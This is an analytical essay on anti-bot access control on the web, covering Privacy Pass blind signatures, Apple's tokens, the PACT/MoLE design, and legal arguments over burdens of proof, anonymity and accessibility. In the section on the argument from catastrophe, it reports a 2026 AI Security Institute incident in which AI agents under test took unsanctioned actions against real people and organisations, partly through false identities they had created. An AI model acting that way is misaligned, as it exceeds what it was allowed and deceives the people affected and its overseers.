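Mozilla traces the original protocol, Privacy Pass, to 2018, when it was meant to spare Tor users some of Cloudflare's CAPTCHAs. After the user solves one puzzle, the browser receives a batch of tokens. On later visits, it submits a token instead of asking the user to solve another puzzle. The site can check that the token is genuine but can't use it to find out who received it, even if the site and the issuer pool their records.

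The IETF has since standardised Privacy Pass in documents called RFCs. RFC 9576 sets out the four roles described earlier, and RFC 9578 gives two methods of issuing tokens. One produces tokens that can be checked only with the issuer's secret key, and the other produces tokens that anyone can check with a public key.

The public-key method uses a blind signature, in which the issuer signs a number without seeing it. The issuer publishes two numbers, N and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. In all the arithmetic, each result is replaced by its remainder after division by N. The issuer picks the three numbers so that raising a number to the power e, and then raising the result to the power d, gives back the original number.

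1. The browser picks a random number m, which will become the token, and a random blinding number r.
2. It sends the issuer b = m × rᵉ.
3. Once the user has passed the check, the issuer returns bᵈ, which equals mᵈ × r.
4. The browser divides by r. This leaves s = mᵈ, the issuer's signature on m.
5. The browser later gives a site m and s, and the site checks that sᵉ = m.

Suppose N = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, and the browser picks m = 5 and r = 2. It calculates 5 × 2³ = 40, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 7. The issuer raises 7 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and returns the remainder, 28, which the browser halves to get 14. The site cubes 14, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 5, which matches m, so the signature is valid. The issuer received only 7, which it would also have received if the browser had picked m = 4 and r = 10, so it can't match the token 5 to the request when the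 token turns up later. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, and the issuer signs a scrambled form of m, because otherwise anyone could pick a signature s first and calculate an m to fit.

The cryptography protects only the token, and Cloudflare notes that IP addresses, cookies, accounts and timing can still link two visits. An issuer could also mark one user by signing their tokens with a key it uses for nobody else, so browsers need a way to check that everyone gets the same key.

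Tokens let bots as well as people solve fewer puzzles. If each solved puzzle yields 30 tokens (an invented figure), a person solves one puzzle for every 30 visits. A bot operator who buys solutions at the prices given earlier also gets 30 times as many visits for the money, so a thousand visits cost between 3 and 10 cents. Sites could limit this by asking for a token more often, but honest users would then run out sooner too.

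Cloudflare has accepted Privacy Pass tokens since 2019 and now handles billions a day, mainly for privacy relay services. According to Mozilla, Apple also uses the protocol for its private AI servers, and the search company Kagi uses it to separate searches from customers' accounts. In these systems, a few parties agree in advance on who issues and who accepts tokens, but the open web has no such agreement.

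### Apple's Private Access Tokens

Apple's version didn't require users to solve a puzzle. *Private Access Tokens* (Hendrickson, Iyengar and colleagues, 2021) proposed tokens that would let a service limit access without tracking its users. The following year, Tatoris and Guerreiro announced in *Private Access Tokens* that Cloudflare would accept the tokens from new versions of Apple's operating systems.

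When someone with a supported iPhone opens a site that uses Cloudflare, Cloudflare asks the browser for a token. The browser contacts Apple, which checks the device and asks Cloudflare's issuer to produce one. Cloudflare then lets the visitor in without a CAPTCHA. Tatoris and Guerreiro expected this to eliminate nearly all CAPTCHAs for people with supported devices. More than 65 per cent of Cloudflare's customers already used the setting that requests tokens automatically, so they didn't have to change anything to take part.

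Apple learns about the device but not which site its owner is visiting, and Cloudflare learns about the site but not the device. Mozilla points out that this separation works only if the attester and the issuer don't collude, because together they could track people. Users may trust two well-known companies not to collude, but they would have much less reason to trust an open system in which any two websites could fill those roles.

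People with an older iPhone, an Android phone or a Linux computer had no token, so they faced Cloudflare's ordinary checks, including CAPTCHAs. Cloudflare said in 2022 that support for other devices was coming soon. But *Private Access Control Tokens (PACT)*, an article by Prosopo, which sells bot detection, reports that Safari remained the only browser to support Apple's tokens.

### When a fast lane becomes a gate

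On the day Apple's tokens launched, an Android user was no worse off than the day before. The risk comes later, as more people get tokens and bots make up more of the remaining traffic, which can start the unraveling described earlier. A site can admit the remaining visitors, give them a puzzle or refuse them. In the notation of the earlier formulas, refusing them costs less than giving them a puzzle when:

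pqH > (1 − p)(C − c − fC)

The left side is the harm done by bots that pass the puzzle, and the right side is how much people benefit from getting a puzzle instead of a refusal. The table below applies this to the invented news site, where 5 per cent of bots have tokens and one person in twenty fails the puzzle.

| Share of bots that pass the puzzle | Site admits everyone until this share of people have tokens | Site refuses visitors without tokens above this share |
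|---|---|---|
| 20% | 35% | 99.0% |
| 50% | 59% | 97.6% |
| 90% | 92% | 95.7% |

Between the two thresholds, the site gives visitors without tokens a puzzle. If the puzzle stops most bots, the site keeps offering it until only about 7,000 people lack tokens. If nine tenths of bots can solve it, the site starts refusing visitors without tokens while about 30,000 people still lack them. The site therefore starts requiring tokens sooner as AI agents get better at solving puzzles.

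Apple's tokens alone could hardly reach these levels, because so many people use other companies' devices. A token that Chrome, Edge and Firefox all supported would have a much better chance.

### A VPN subscriber under PACT

PACT began as a problem statement by engineers at Mozilla and Google. Trouton (2025), one of the Google engineers, proposed it for discussion in the Anti-Fraud Community Group of the W3C, which develops web standards. In May 2026, Cloudflare hosted a workshop in London where participants combined several technical proposals into one design. According to Schlesinger (2026), their highest priority was to let a check on one site count on others. Cloudflare announced the project on 22 June with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify, which runs online shops and wants fewer purchases interrupted by challenges.

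Consider again the reader who opens a news page through a VPN. If the VPN company took part in PACT, the process would have four steps:

1. The reader logs in to the VPN company's website. The company acts as an Anchor, an organisation that can vouch for people because they have something an abuser can't cheaply obtain in bulk, in this case a paid subscription. It gives the browser a batch of Endorsements, which are tokens like those in Privacy Pass.
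2. The reader opens the news site, which has chosen a Moderator to manage its rate limits. The site can be its own Moderator or share one with other sites.
3. The browser spends an Endorsement. The Moderator learns that an Anchor it trusts has vouched for the visitor, but not which Anchor, and returns a Credential (PACT gives this word a narrower meaning) with a starting balance.
4. The browser presents the Credential as the reader moves around the site. The Moderator raises or lowers the balance in response to the reader's behaviour.

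All of this happens in the background. In the earlier example, 500 VPN subscribers shared one address's limit of 100 requests a second. With PACT, the site could apply its usual limit of ten requests a second to each subscriber. If one of them started scraping the site, the Moderator could restrict that person's Credential without affecting the other 499.

If sites shared a Moderator, a person's behaviour on one site would raise or lower their access to all of them. Mozilla argues that sites can already do this with a shared account system. But a customer with an account can at least tell the company which account to look at. Somebody whose Credential wrongly loses its balance would find it hard to appeal, because the design prevents the Moderator from identifying which visits were theirs. They could use up another Endorsement to start again, but an abuser could do the same.

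### Hiding the Anchor

An Endorsement that named its Anchor could reveal something sensitive. If a clinic vouched for its patients, for example, the news site would learn that the reader was one of them. The combination of Anchors that had endorsed a user could also identify that person. With 20 Anchors, there are 2²⁰ possible combinations, or about a million.

PACT therefore uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows only that the Endorsement came from one of the Anchors on the Moderator's list. Mozilla calls this issuer blinding. If the list had only one Anchor, the proof would identify it, so browsers would presumably need to reject very short lists.

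Hiding the Anchor also makes it harder to find an Anchor that vouches for spammers. Mozilla proposes counting abuse privately, using techniques like those in its Prio system. Suppose a browser has to report 1 if it used a particular Anchor and 0 if it didn't. It picks a random number a, then sends a to one server and its report minus a to another. Neither server can work out the report alone. When the servers combine their totals, the random numbers cancel out and leave the number of visitors who used the Anchor. A Moderator could compare the counts for abusive and ordinary traffic and drop an Anchor with a bad score. As with Apple's tokens, users would have to trust the parties involved, here the two servers, not to put together the two halves of an individual report.

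Dropping an Anchor would hurt everyone it had endorsed, much as abuse from a Tor exit hurts all of that exit's users. This should happen less often under PACT, because the Moderator can restrict individual abusers before it has to drop their Anchor.

### Balances that can change

An ordinary Privacy Pass issuer can do little about a client that behaves well only until it has its tokens. Cloudflare describes a client that receives 100 tokens and starts using too many resources after a session or two. There is no way to cancel its remaining tokens.

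PACT can address this with Anonymous Credit Tokens, which Schlesinger and Meunier (2025), in *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Credit Tokens*, adapted for use with Privacy Pass. Suppose that a Credential has a balance of b credits. The browser spends s credits and proves that b is at least s, without revealing b. The Moderator then returns a new Credential with a refund of t credits, so the balance becomes:

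b − s + t

If a reader starts with 100 credits and spends 10 on a page, a refund of 12 raises the balance to 102. A scraper that gets no refunds runs out after ten pages. If an attack is obvious, the Moderator can refuse to return a Credential, and the attacker loses the whole balance. According to slides from an IETF meeting, only one request can use a credit token at a time, which would make it harder to share a Credential among a thousand machines.

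### Under a limit, human or not

None of these steps shows that the visitor is human. A VPN company may have customers who run bots, and those customers' Endorsements are as valid as anyone else's. The site learns only whether the visitor has a valid Credential that is still within the rate limit. Mozilla thinks this check is enough to stop abuse that depends on scale, because an attacker would need a new source of Endorsements each time the balances ran out.

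An AI agent could carry its user's Credentials, which would make the user accountable for what the agent did. Alternatively, the agent's operator could act as an Anchor and vouch for all its agents, and each site could decide whether to accept that Anchor. Either way, the site wouldn't have to work out whether a person or a program was clicking.

Cloudflare's June announcement described PACT differently, as a way for sites with strong knowledge of "personhood" to help prove that "a human is in the loop". This is hard to reconcile with Mozilla's design, or with Cloudflare's argument in April that the distinction between bots and humans is not what matters. The difference in purpose also affects who can get an Endorsement. A Moderator that wants a limit on each visitor can accept a paid subscription, but one that wants proof of a human may prefer Anchors that check faces or identity documents.

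A news page that depends on advertising would probably keep its other bot checks even if PACT worked as planned, because a well-behaved agent with plenty of credit may never display the ads.

### A visitor with no Endorsement

Some people have no subscription, no established account and no phone number of their own. Others could get an Endorsement but have reason not to. A Tor user, for example, would have to log in somewhere to get one, which reveals an account to the Anchor even if it doesn't reveal later visits. A private window might also start without any Endorsements, a case Mozilla's account of the design doesn't address.

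Mozilla says a visitor with no Endorsement could earn a Credential by solving a CAPTCHA, creating an account or logging in through another company. The system then "degrades to today's experience rather than locking the user out". But this fallback relies partly on CAPTCHAs, which Mozilla considers ineffective against bots.

Abusers would also use the fallback if it were the cheapest way in. Suppose a VPN subscription costs $5 a month and provides ten Endorsements, so each Credential costs an abuser 50 cents. A CAPTCHA solution costs at most 0.3 cents. If both led to the same starting balance, an abuser would buy the CAPTCHA solution, and requiring an Endorsement would add almost no protection. The Moderator would have to make the fallback harder, give it a smaller balance or remove it.

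A smaller balance would be the best of these options for people without Endorsements. They could start with enough credit for a few pages and earn more through ordinary use. This might even improve on the present, when someone who solves a CAPTCHA on one site often has to solve another on the next. But they would still need to solve the first CAPTCHA, and their browser would have to keep the Credential between visits.

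A harder puzzle would exclude more people, and the design doesn't require sites to keep a fallback. As the table above shows, the news site's operator would do better to refuse visitors without tokens once nearly everybody else had them. The operator could require an account instead, but people seeking privacy would then have to give the information they were trying to protect. Mozilla's fallback therefore helps people who can pass today's checks, on sites that choose to keep them. "Today's experience" would also get worse if sites became more suspicious of the remaining visitors without tokens.

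More Anchors would help, since a public library, for instance, could vouch for its cardholders, including those without a passport or a smartphone. But because the Moderator can't tell which Anchor vouched for a visitor, it has to give every endorsed visitor the same starting balance. Mozilla says that balance has to be set for the weakest Anchor on the list.

Suppose a Moderator wants abuse to cost at least a tenth of a cent per request. It could allow 500 requests for the VPN company's 50-cent Endorsement, but only 50 for an Endorsement from a free email account that costs an abuser 5 cents. If it accepts both, everybody starts with 50. If it dropped the email provider, it could give VPN subscribers 500, but people who can't afford a subscription would lose out. Mozilla replies that the limit applies only at the start, since people who behave well can build up their balance. That reduces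 the pressure to drop weaker Anchors but doesn't remove it, because every first-time visitor to a site still gets only the starting balance.

### Who gets to vouch

Mozilla acknowledges that cautious sites may trust only a few Anchors, which would create a new kind of gatekeeper. Large account providers would have an advantage, because each could vouch for a huge number of people. Google and Microsoft, which both have many account holders, are helping to develop PACT.

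Prosopo raises the same concern and notes that the policies and public logs for website certificates took about two decades to develop. PACT has nothing equivalent, and a public log of individual tokens would undermine the privacy they are meant to provide. Prosopo has a commercial interest in sites still needing its product, but its comparison is fair.

Mozilla argues that a new company can join without permission from a dominant one, because each site chooses its Moderator and each Moderator chooses its Anchors. Private abuse scores would help Moderators judge unfamiliar Anchors. Mozilla concedes that the design can't reverse the web's tendency towards centralisation. A small Anchor would still have to persuade Moderators to try it before it had a score, and a company such as Cloudflare could become the Moderator for a large part of the web.

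Endorsements would also be worth selling. Farms could collect them from thousands of accounts and pass them to bots, as Adler and colleagues expected would happen with personhood credentials. Adjustable balances would limit what each Endorsement could do, but a farm could keep supplying more. Moderators would then have reason to prefer Anchors whose Endorsements are hardest to obtain in bulk. Secure hardware is hard to fake, so token farming could lead back to device attestation, which Mozilla wants to avoid.

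cside (2026), a browser-security company whose founder co-chairs the Anti-Fraud Community Group, reports that PACT explicitly aims not to exclude people because of their hardware, platform or browser. The same group is also discussing a separate proposal for device integrity checks. As described so far, PACT wouldn't stop a phone manufacturer from becoming an Anchor, or a Moderator from trusting only phone manufacturers. That would exclude people with older devices, as Cloudflare has warned.

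Prosopo mainly objects that PACT does nothing about abusers who never ask for a token. A scraper that uses home internet addresses and imitates an ordinary browser looks the same to the site as an honest person without a token. Prosopo argues that sites will still need to check unattested visitors by other means. It points out that, alongside PACT, Cloudflare launched Precursor, which analyses mouse movements and other behaviour.

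This is right about detection, and a company selling such checks would be expected to say it. But Prosopo assumes that tokens will depend on device attestation, and so counts desktop Linux users among those who can't get them. In Mozilla's design, a Linux user with a VPN subscription could get an Endorsement. PACT would also affect the unattested group indirectly, by leaving fewer honest people in it alongside the abusers. A site might then decide that blocking the abusers was worth turning away everyone else in the group.

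Apple's absence would delay that. Prosopo sees it as a weakness, because sites would have to admit Safari users without a token or keep showing them CAPTCHAs. It would also protect other people without tokens, like the holdback in Web Environment Integrity. If 15 per cent of the people on the invented site used Safari and had no token, the unattested group would include 285,000 bots and at least 105,000 people. Bots would make up at most 73 per cent of the group, below the 90 per cent at which the news page refuses visitors. This protection would disappear if Apple joined, or if sites accepted Apple's existing tokens as well as PACT's.

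### The trilemma and the open-access test

Cloudflare describes a trilemma in which a system for controlling access can have only two of three properties: decentralisation, anonymity and accountability.

| What the system keeps | What it gives up | Cloudflare's example |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralised and anonymous | Accountability | The web by default, where a blocked client can return with a new account |
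| Decentralised and accountable | Anonymity | "Log in with" buttons, which reveal activity to another company |
| Anonymous and accountable | Decentralisation | No widely deployed system, since it would probably need central rules and enforcement |

Cloudflare offers this as an observation rather than a proof, and PACT is an attempt to achieve all three. Anyone could become an Anchor, visits would stay unlinkable, and a visitor who behaved badly would forfeit their balance. The conflict returns when an Anchor vouches for 10,000 bots and somebody has to exclude it, a decision PACT leaves to each Moderator. If most sites chose the same few Moderators, those companies would in effect set the rules for everybody. Cloudflare says decentralisation is mandatory on the open web but that it doesn't yet fully know how to achieve it.

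Cloudflare also proposes a test for any new method of access control. Anyone, anywhere in the world, should be able to build their own device and browser, use any operating system and still reach the web. Cloudflare says "we should stop" if attestation from particular manufacturers becomes the only workable signal.

Apple's tokens would fail this test if sites required them. As long as the tokens only let people skip a CAPTCHA, someone with a homemade computer can still reach the site by solving one. PACT does better in principle, because an Endorsement can depend on a subscription or an account instead of a device. But the test doesn't mention people who have an ordinary phone and browser but no Anchor to vouch for them. It also doesn't specify who would decide that a system had failed, or how they would withdraw it once millions of sites relied on it.

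Cloudflare argues for going ahead much as it does for signed bots, on the grounds that the alternatives are worse. Fingerprinting collects information that people can't easily see, whereas with a token the browser can show users what a site requests and restrict unreasonable requests. This is a good argument for replacing fingerprinting, but sites could easily use both.

### From drafts to a browser setting

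On 6 July 2026, engineers from Google, Mozilla and Cloudflare submitted the design to the IETF under another name, MoLE (Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements). The IETF's *MoLE Architecture* (2026) describes the roles and the privacy requirements, which should hold even if participants collude. The IETF's *MoLE Protocols* (2026) offers two ways to hide the Anchor and three kinds of updatable Credential, and *MoLE HTTP Transport* (Jackson and Meunier, 2026) explains how browsers and sites would exchange them. These are individual drafts, which anyone can submit, not approved standards. The IETF has created a mailing list for the project, but according to the announcement, the list doesn't belong to a working group.

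The IETF's *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), the alternative to signed bots mentioned earlier, builds on the design. It uses the same roles, with an Anchor that checks whether a bot complies with a policy.

PACT was not yet in use at the end of July (Manic, 2026, *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet*). In August, Microsoft began testing a related feature, Automatic Verification, in Canary, an early test version of Edge. Prosopo, citing a news report, says the feature lets someone who recently solved a CAPTCHA on one participating site skip the CAPTCHA on another. The news report doesn't mention PACT, and Prosopo says the feature builds on Private State Tokens, an earlier Google system, and a list of issuers that Microsoft trusts. Automatic Verification is closer to the original Privacy Pass than to Mozilla's full design, and it doesn't help people who can't solve the first CAPTCHA.

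## Arguments over who should carry the burden

All the schemes described so far leave some honest people without proof, so somebody has to decide who loses when proof is missing. Courts face the same problem when two parties disagree and neither produces evidence. Legal scholars have argued that a good rule depends on who can produce the evidence more easily, which mistake does more harm, and how the rule changes people's behaviour. Unlike a court, a website is one of the parties, and it also writes the rule and decides the case.

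### The cost of producing evidence

Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, consider a lawsuit over whether some event happened, in which either side can pay to present evidence that would settle the matter. If the plaintiff has the burden of proof, she presents the evidence whenever it supports her, and the defendant spends nothing. If the defendant has the burden, he pays whenever the evidence supports him. To keep the expected cost down, a court should give the plaintiff the burden when:

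(probability that the event happened) × (plaintiff's cost of showing it) < (probability that it did not) × (defendant's cost of showing that)

Now suppose that a site suspects a visitor of being an abusive bot, and let p be the probability that it is right. If s is the site's cost of showing this and v is a person's cost of showing the opposite, the site should have the burden when:

ps < (1 − p)v

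If analysing a visitor's behaviour costs the site 0.1 cents (an invented figure) and a CAPTCHA takes 1.2 cents' worth of a person's time, as calculated earlier, the site should produce the evidence unless p is above 92 per cent. No row of the first table for the invented site has a p that high. If a browser can send a token in the background at a cost of 0.01 cents, the limit falls to 9 per cent. The cost argument therefore supports asking for proof only from people who can give it almost for free.

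The model assumes that both sides can obtain the evidence. Hay and Spier give the example of a defendant who has a reliable videotape of what happened. If he doesn't show it, a court that knows he has it can conclude that the tape would hurt his case. A site can draw the same conclusion from a missing token only if the visitor could have sent one, as in the unraveling described earlier. The site may also lack evidence, since a first request contains so little information.

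A court in this model tries to minimise the total that both sides spend. A website pays only its own share, so it has a reason to put the burden of proof on visitors even when that raises the total.

### Mistakes and behaviour

Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, asks how strong evidence should have to be. He criticises the usual standard in civil cases, "more likely than not", because it ignores the consequences of a mistake. No doctor would recommend surgery for a patient who was 51 per cent likely to have a disease without considering what the operation might do to a healthy person. The threshold formula used for the news page weighs consequences in the same way.

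Kaplow also points out that high stakes don't settle the matter by themselves, because multiplying the harm from both mistakes by the same number doesn't change the balance between them. A benefits agency can lose a lot of money to fraud, for example, but a claimant it wrongly refuses also loses a lot.

When a rule punishes people for what they have done, Kaplow weighs how many harmful acts it deters against how many harmless ones it discourages, which he calls chilling. The rule should require strong evidence if the harmful acts do little damage and are hard to deter, and if it would chill a lot of harmless activity. A news page that makes visitors solve a puzzle fits this description fairly well, since a scraper can buy a solution for a fraction of a cent while an impatient reader leaves. Weak evidence is enough if the damage is extreme, the offenders are easy to deter and there is little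 harmless activity to chill. Creating accounts in bulk is closer to this case, because a small cost per account adds up for a spammer who needs 10,000 accounts, and hardly any honest person needs that many.

A check at a site's entrance is more like a licence than a punishment, because it determines whether a visit may go ahead. Kaplow analyses licences separately. A fine mainly deters people who had little to gain from breaking the rule, whereas a licensing authority that refuses on thin evidence turns away people more or less at random, including some with a great deal to gain. The loss from refusing a person should therefore be counted as the average value of the visits refused, including visits by people who have no other way to get the information.

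A challenge such as a puzzle would avoid this problem only if everybody found it equally hard. People who badly want to get in will put up with a puzzle, but a blind person applying for a job may want to get in more than anyone and still fail it.

### Why a site might suspect everyone

The case for suspicion starts with fairness to the site's owner, who didn't send the bots but pays for the extra servers, the refunds and the moderators' time. If a volunteer-run forum gets 200 spam accounts a day and each takes a minute to review, its volunteers spend more than three hours a day cleaning up after spammers. Even W3C's *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* (2021), a working group's draft that is highly critical of these tests, accepts that sites need some way to exclude bots and that a login alone isn't enough.

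The owner can also appeal to property rights. An owner may charge for admission, admit only members or close the site, and asking for a token is milder than any of these. A visitor who dislikes the terms can usually go to another site.

The most persuasive argument against default-allow is that a site can't see what a visitor intends. Someone with a stolen password sends the same login request as the real customer, so a bank that waits for bad behaviour may find out only after the money has gone. Punishment afterwards hardly deters thieves if the bank doesn't know who they are. Default-allow works when early bad behaviour does little harm and the site can stop it from continuing, but neither is true for the bank.

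### Why a site might admit everyone

Defenders of open admission reply that no credential can prove its holder won't abuse the site. An honest visitor who goes to the trouble of getting one still hasn't proved this, and a patient abuser can get the same credential.

They also argue that anonymity protects free speech. Kaye (2015) made this argument in *Report of the Special Rapporteur* as the UN's independent expert on freedom of expression. Anonymity lets people look for information and form opinions without fear of punishment, and under heavy censorship a VPN or Tor may be the only way to do so. Kaye concluded that a government may restrict anonymity only under a clear law and for one of a few legitimate purposes, and must show that the restriction is necessary and proportionate. The government's burden is very high if the measure affects many people who pose no threat.

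Kaye objected to treating privacy tools as evidence of guilt. Ethiopian prosecutors had done this when they charged a group of bloggers, suggesting that training in secure communication was itself a sign of crime. He also urged governments not to require people to identify themselves to use online services or to register their SIM cards.

The last argument is about who bears the burden. Treating unattested traffic as suspect by default has almost no effect on people with new phones. It falls most heavily on people with old phones, no documents or a disability, who are often poorer and have fewer alternatives. In Jharkhand, the ration check similarly did the most harm to households that hadn't linked an identity number.

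### How each side answers

People who favor treating unattested traffic with suspicion can accept that nobody can prove good intentions. A site can instead ask for something that is hard to get in bulk, as in PACT, which is enough to counter spam and mass scraping. But this argument justifies only a limit on how much each visitor may do, and a person reading one article is well below any sensible limit.

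They can also point out that Kaye's tests bind governments. He draws no firm conclusions about companies in his report, although he asks them to reconsider policies that restrict anonymity. A gardening forum that refuses Tor users isn't a censor, and those users can read about gardening elsewhere.

That answer is good for one forum but weaker for a large part of the web, because one company's choice, such as Cloudflare's defaults, can close many sites to the same person at once. Governments also push private sites to be more suspicious of their users. Kaye describes *Delfi v. Estonia*, in which the European Court of Human Rights upheld a law that made a news site liable for anonymous readers' defamatory comments. He expected such laws to make sites demand real names or, if they couldn't afford to screen comments, stop accepting them.

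The fairness argument applies to both sides, because neither the site nor the honest visitor sent the bots. It therefore makes sense to ask which can better absorb the loss. A large shop can buy filtering software and spread the cost over millions of sales, whereas a refused customer bears the whole loss. A volunteer forum has no sales to spread the cost over, and its moderators may give up. This makes the case for suspecting unattested visitors stronger for small sites than for large ones, though only large companies can afford to build elaborate checks.

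### The argument from catastrophe

AI agents have led to a new version of the argument for suspicion. If a single unnoticed agent could cause a disaster, it may seem reckless to let in any visitor who can't show who or what they are. This concern has some basis. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes agents under test that took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the live internet, partly by using false identities they had created.

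The size of the possible harm doesn't show that screening unattested traffic would prevent it. By the earlier threshold formula, a large enough harm would also justify refusing attested visitors. Kaplow's conditions for acting on weak evidence also require more than the extreme harm on which the argument relies. The check must deter that harm without chilling much harmless activity. Screening every unattested visit to every website would affect an enormous amount of harmless reading, so its supporters need to show that it would stop dangerous agents.

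That is doubtful, because an agent can arrive with good credentials. Perplexity's Comet works from its user's own computer and Amazon account. Other agents can open accounts, and criminals can buy or steal existing ones. If 60 per cent of dangerous agents had an accepted credential and screening stopped half of the rest, it would prevent only 20 per cent of the attacks, while every person without a credential would face the check.

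An agent may also have many targets. If it can do its damage through any of 20 sites, and each independently stops it nine times out of ten, it has an 88 per cent chance of getting into at least one.

Whoever runs the agent can protect all 20 sites at once by limiting which addresses it can reach, watching what it does and shutting it down. After its incident, AISI decided that giving agents internet access in its tests should require a justification instead of being the default. This is also a default-suspect policy, but it puts the burden on the organisation that chose to run the agent and knows most about it, and other internet users don't have to do anything.

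Operators can't carry the whole burden, because some are careless and others are criminals who will ignore any duty to supervise their agents. Sites therefore still need defences where an agent could do serious harm, and it is usually best to check the dangerous action itself. A laboratory supplier should examine an order for a hazardous chemical even if it comes from a verified account, but it doesn't need to know who is reading its opening hours.

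### Different services, different defaults

The same reasoning applies to less serious harms. The harm from each of the two mistakes depends on what the visitor is trying to do, so a single default for a whole website is hard to defend.

| What the visitor wants to do | Cost of admitting an abuser | Cost of refusing a person | Default that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a public page | Some server load or lost advertising | Losing information, perhaps with no other source | Allow, with a rate limit |
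| Post a comment | Spam or harassment, which moderators can remove but people may already have seen | Losing a say in the discussion | Allow a little at first, then more |
| Open an account | A base for repeated abuse | Losing everything behind the login | Ask for proof, with several ways to give it |
| Claim a public benefit | Money paid to a fraudster | Losing income or food | Let anyone start a claim, then check the claim |

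The case for allowing unattested traffic by default is strongest for reading, because a site can slow down a client that makes too many requests before it does much damage. A scraper that spreads its requests over thousands of addresses weakens that case, but requiring every reader to prove they are human is a heavy burden to impose over lost advertising revenue.

A site can require more proof as a user posts more, much as email providers do with their volume threshold. Someone who wants to correct one error shouldn't need the same proof as someone who wants to send 5,000 messages. A forum can also hold a newcomer's first few posts until a moderator has seen them. This protects other members from harassment better than removing posts later, though it gives moderators more to read.

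Opening an account justifies a more demanding check than a single page view does, because an abuser who gets through can use the account for months. A wrongly refused person also stays out for months, which strengthens the case for accepting more than one kind of proof.

With public benefits, the stakes are high on both sides, and a claimant can't apply to a different government. The agency must eventually establish who the claimant is and whether they qualify. A bot check on the first page of the form establishes neither, and it can stop an eligible person before any official learns that they tried to apply. Kaye's tests apply directly because a government is imposing the restriction. It would have to explain why a less intrusive check, such as an interview later in the process, wouldn't be enough.

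### Legal duties to offer another way in

The law already puts part of the burden on the site, most clearly when a test excludes disabled people. The W3C's accessibility guidelines (WCAG) allow a CAPTCHA only if the site describes its purpose in text that software can read aloud and offers versions that rely on different senses, such as hearing instead of sight. In Ireland, the Centre for Excellence in Universal Design's *Where possible, avoid the use of CAPTCHAs* recommends doing without them if possible and otherwise providing more than one format.

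A site can meet the WCAG conditions and still lock some people out. According to the W3C draft, audio tests are distorted to defeat speech recognition, often can't be paused or replayed, and are useless to someone who is both deaf and blind. Google's reCAPTCHA v2 also sometimes withheld the audio test and showed a message that the user's computer or network might be sending automated queries. A blind person on a VPN could lose the audio test because of someone else's traffic on the same VPN. This is a particular concern for the phone scan described earlier, since the audio test is one of Google's fallbacks for people who can't complete the scan.

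The W3C draft recommends that sites base the difficulty of a test on evidence of attacks. A site should use a honeypot (a decoy that only bots are likely to respond to) if that is enough, and switch to something stronger only when it has evidence that it needs to. Sites should also challenge people as rarely as possible and let them choose between tests that draw on different abilities. The draft favors checks that ask nothing of the visitor, but warns that some collect a lot of personal data. Under these recommendations, a site would have to justify each test before a visitor had to pass it. The recommendations have no legal force by themselves, and W3C describes the document as work in progress.

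Disabled customers have won cases over inaccessible websites in the United States. Guillermo Robles, who is blind, sued Domino's Pizza under the Americans with Disabilities Act. A federal court dismissed the case, but an appeals court revived it. In June 2021 a judge ruled that the company's website violated the Act and California law (LFLegal, *Another Big Win in the Domino's Pizza Accessibility Saga*, 2021). The judge also ordered Domino's to fix the site, according to Brown Goldstein & Levy, a law firm that represented Robles.

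A similar lawsuit against the clothing company Fashion Nova led to a $5.15 million settlement after five years. Disabled people who had tried to use the site in California could claim up to $4,000 each (LFLegal, 2025). The US Justice Department asked the judge to reject the deal, arguing that it paid the lawyers generously, gave little to most of the people they represented, and didn't guarantee an accessible website (LFLegal published the objection).

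Neither case was about a CAPTCHA, but a blind customer who can't pass one is also unable to buy anything. Both cases show how slow redress is. Disability law also doesn't help people whose only problem is an old phone or a shared address.

European data-protection law covers more people, but only for important decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or that the person has explicitly consented to, but the company must still let the person ask for human review and contest the result. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A CAPTCHA on a news page probably wouldn't count as a significant decision, but a bot score that stopped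 somebody from claiming a benefit might.

The company that supplies the score may also be responsible. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency itself makes an automated decision when it produces a score that a lender relies on heavily. Companies that score visitors for websites could face the same argument if a refusal has serious consequences.

In July 2024, an Amsterdam court applied Article 22 of the GDPR to X, which had used an automated system to restrict Danny Mekić's account, making it harder to find. The court ruled that X owed him an explanation because the restriction affected him significantly. Mekić had an account, so he could show which decision he was challenging. Someone whose request was blocked before they reached a site would first have to prove that the request was theirs, and a Tor user would have to give up their anonymity to do so.
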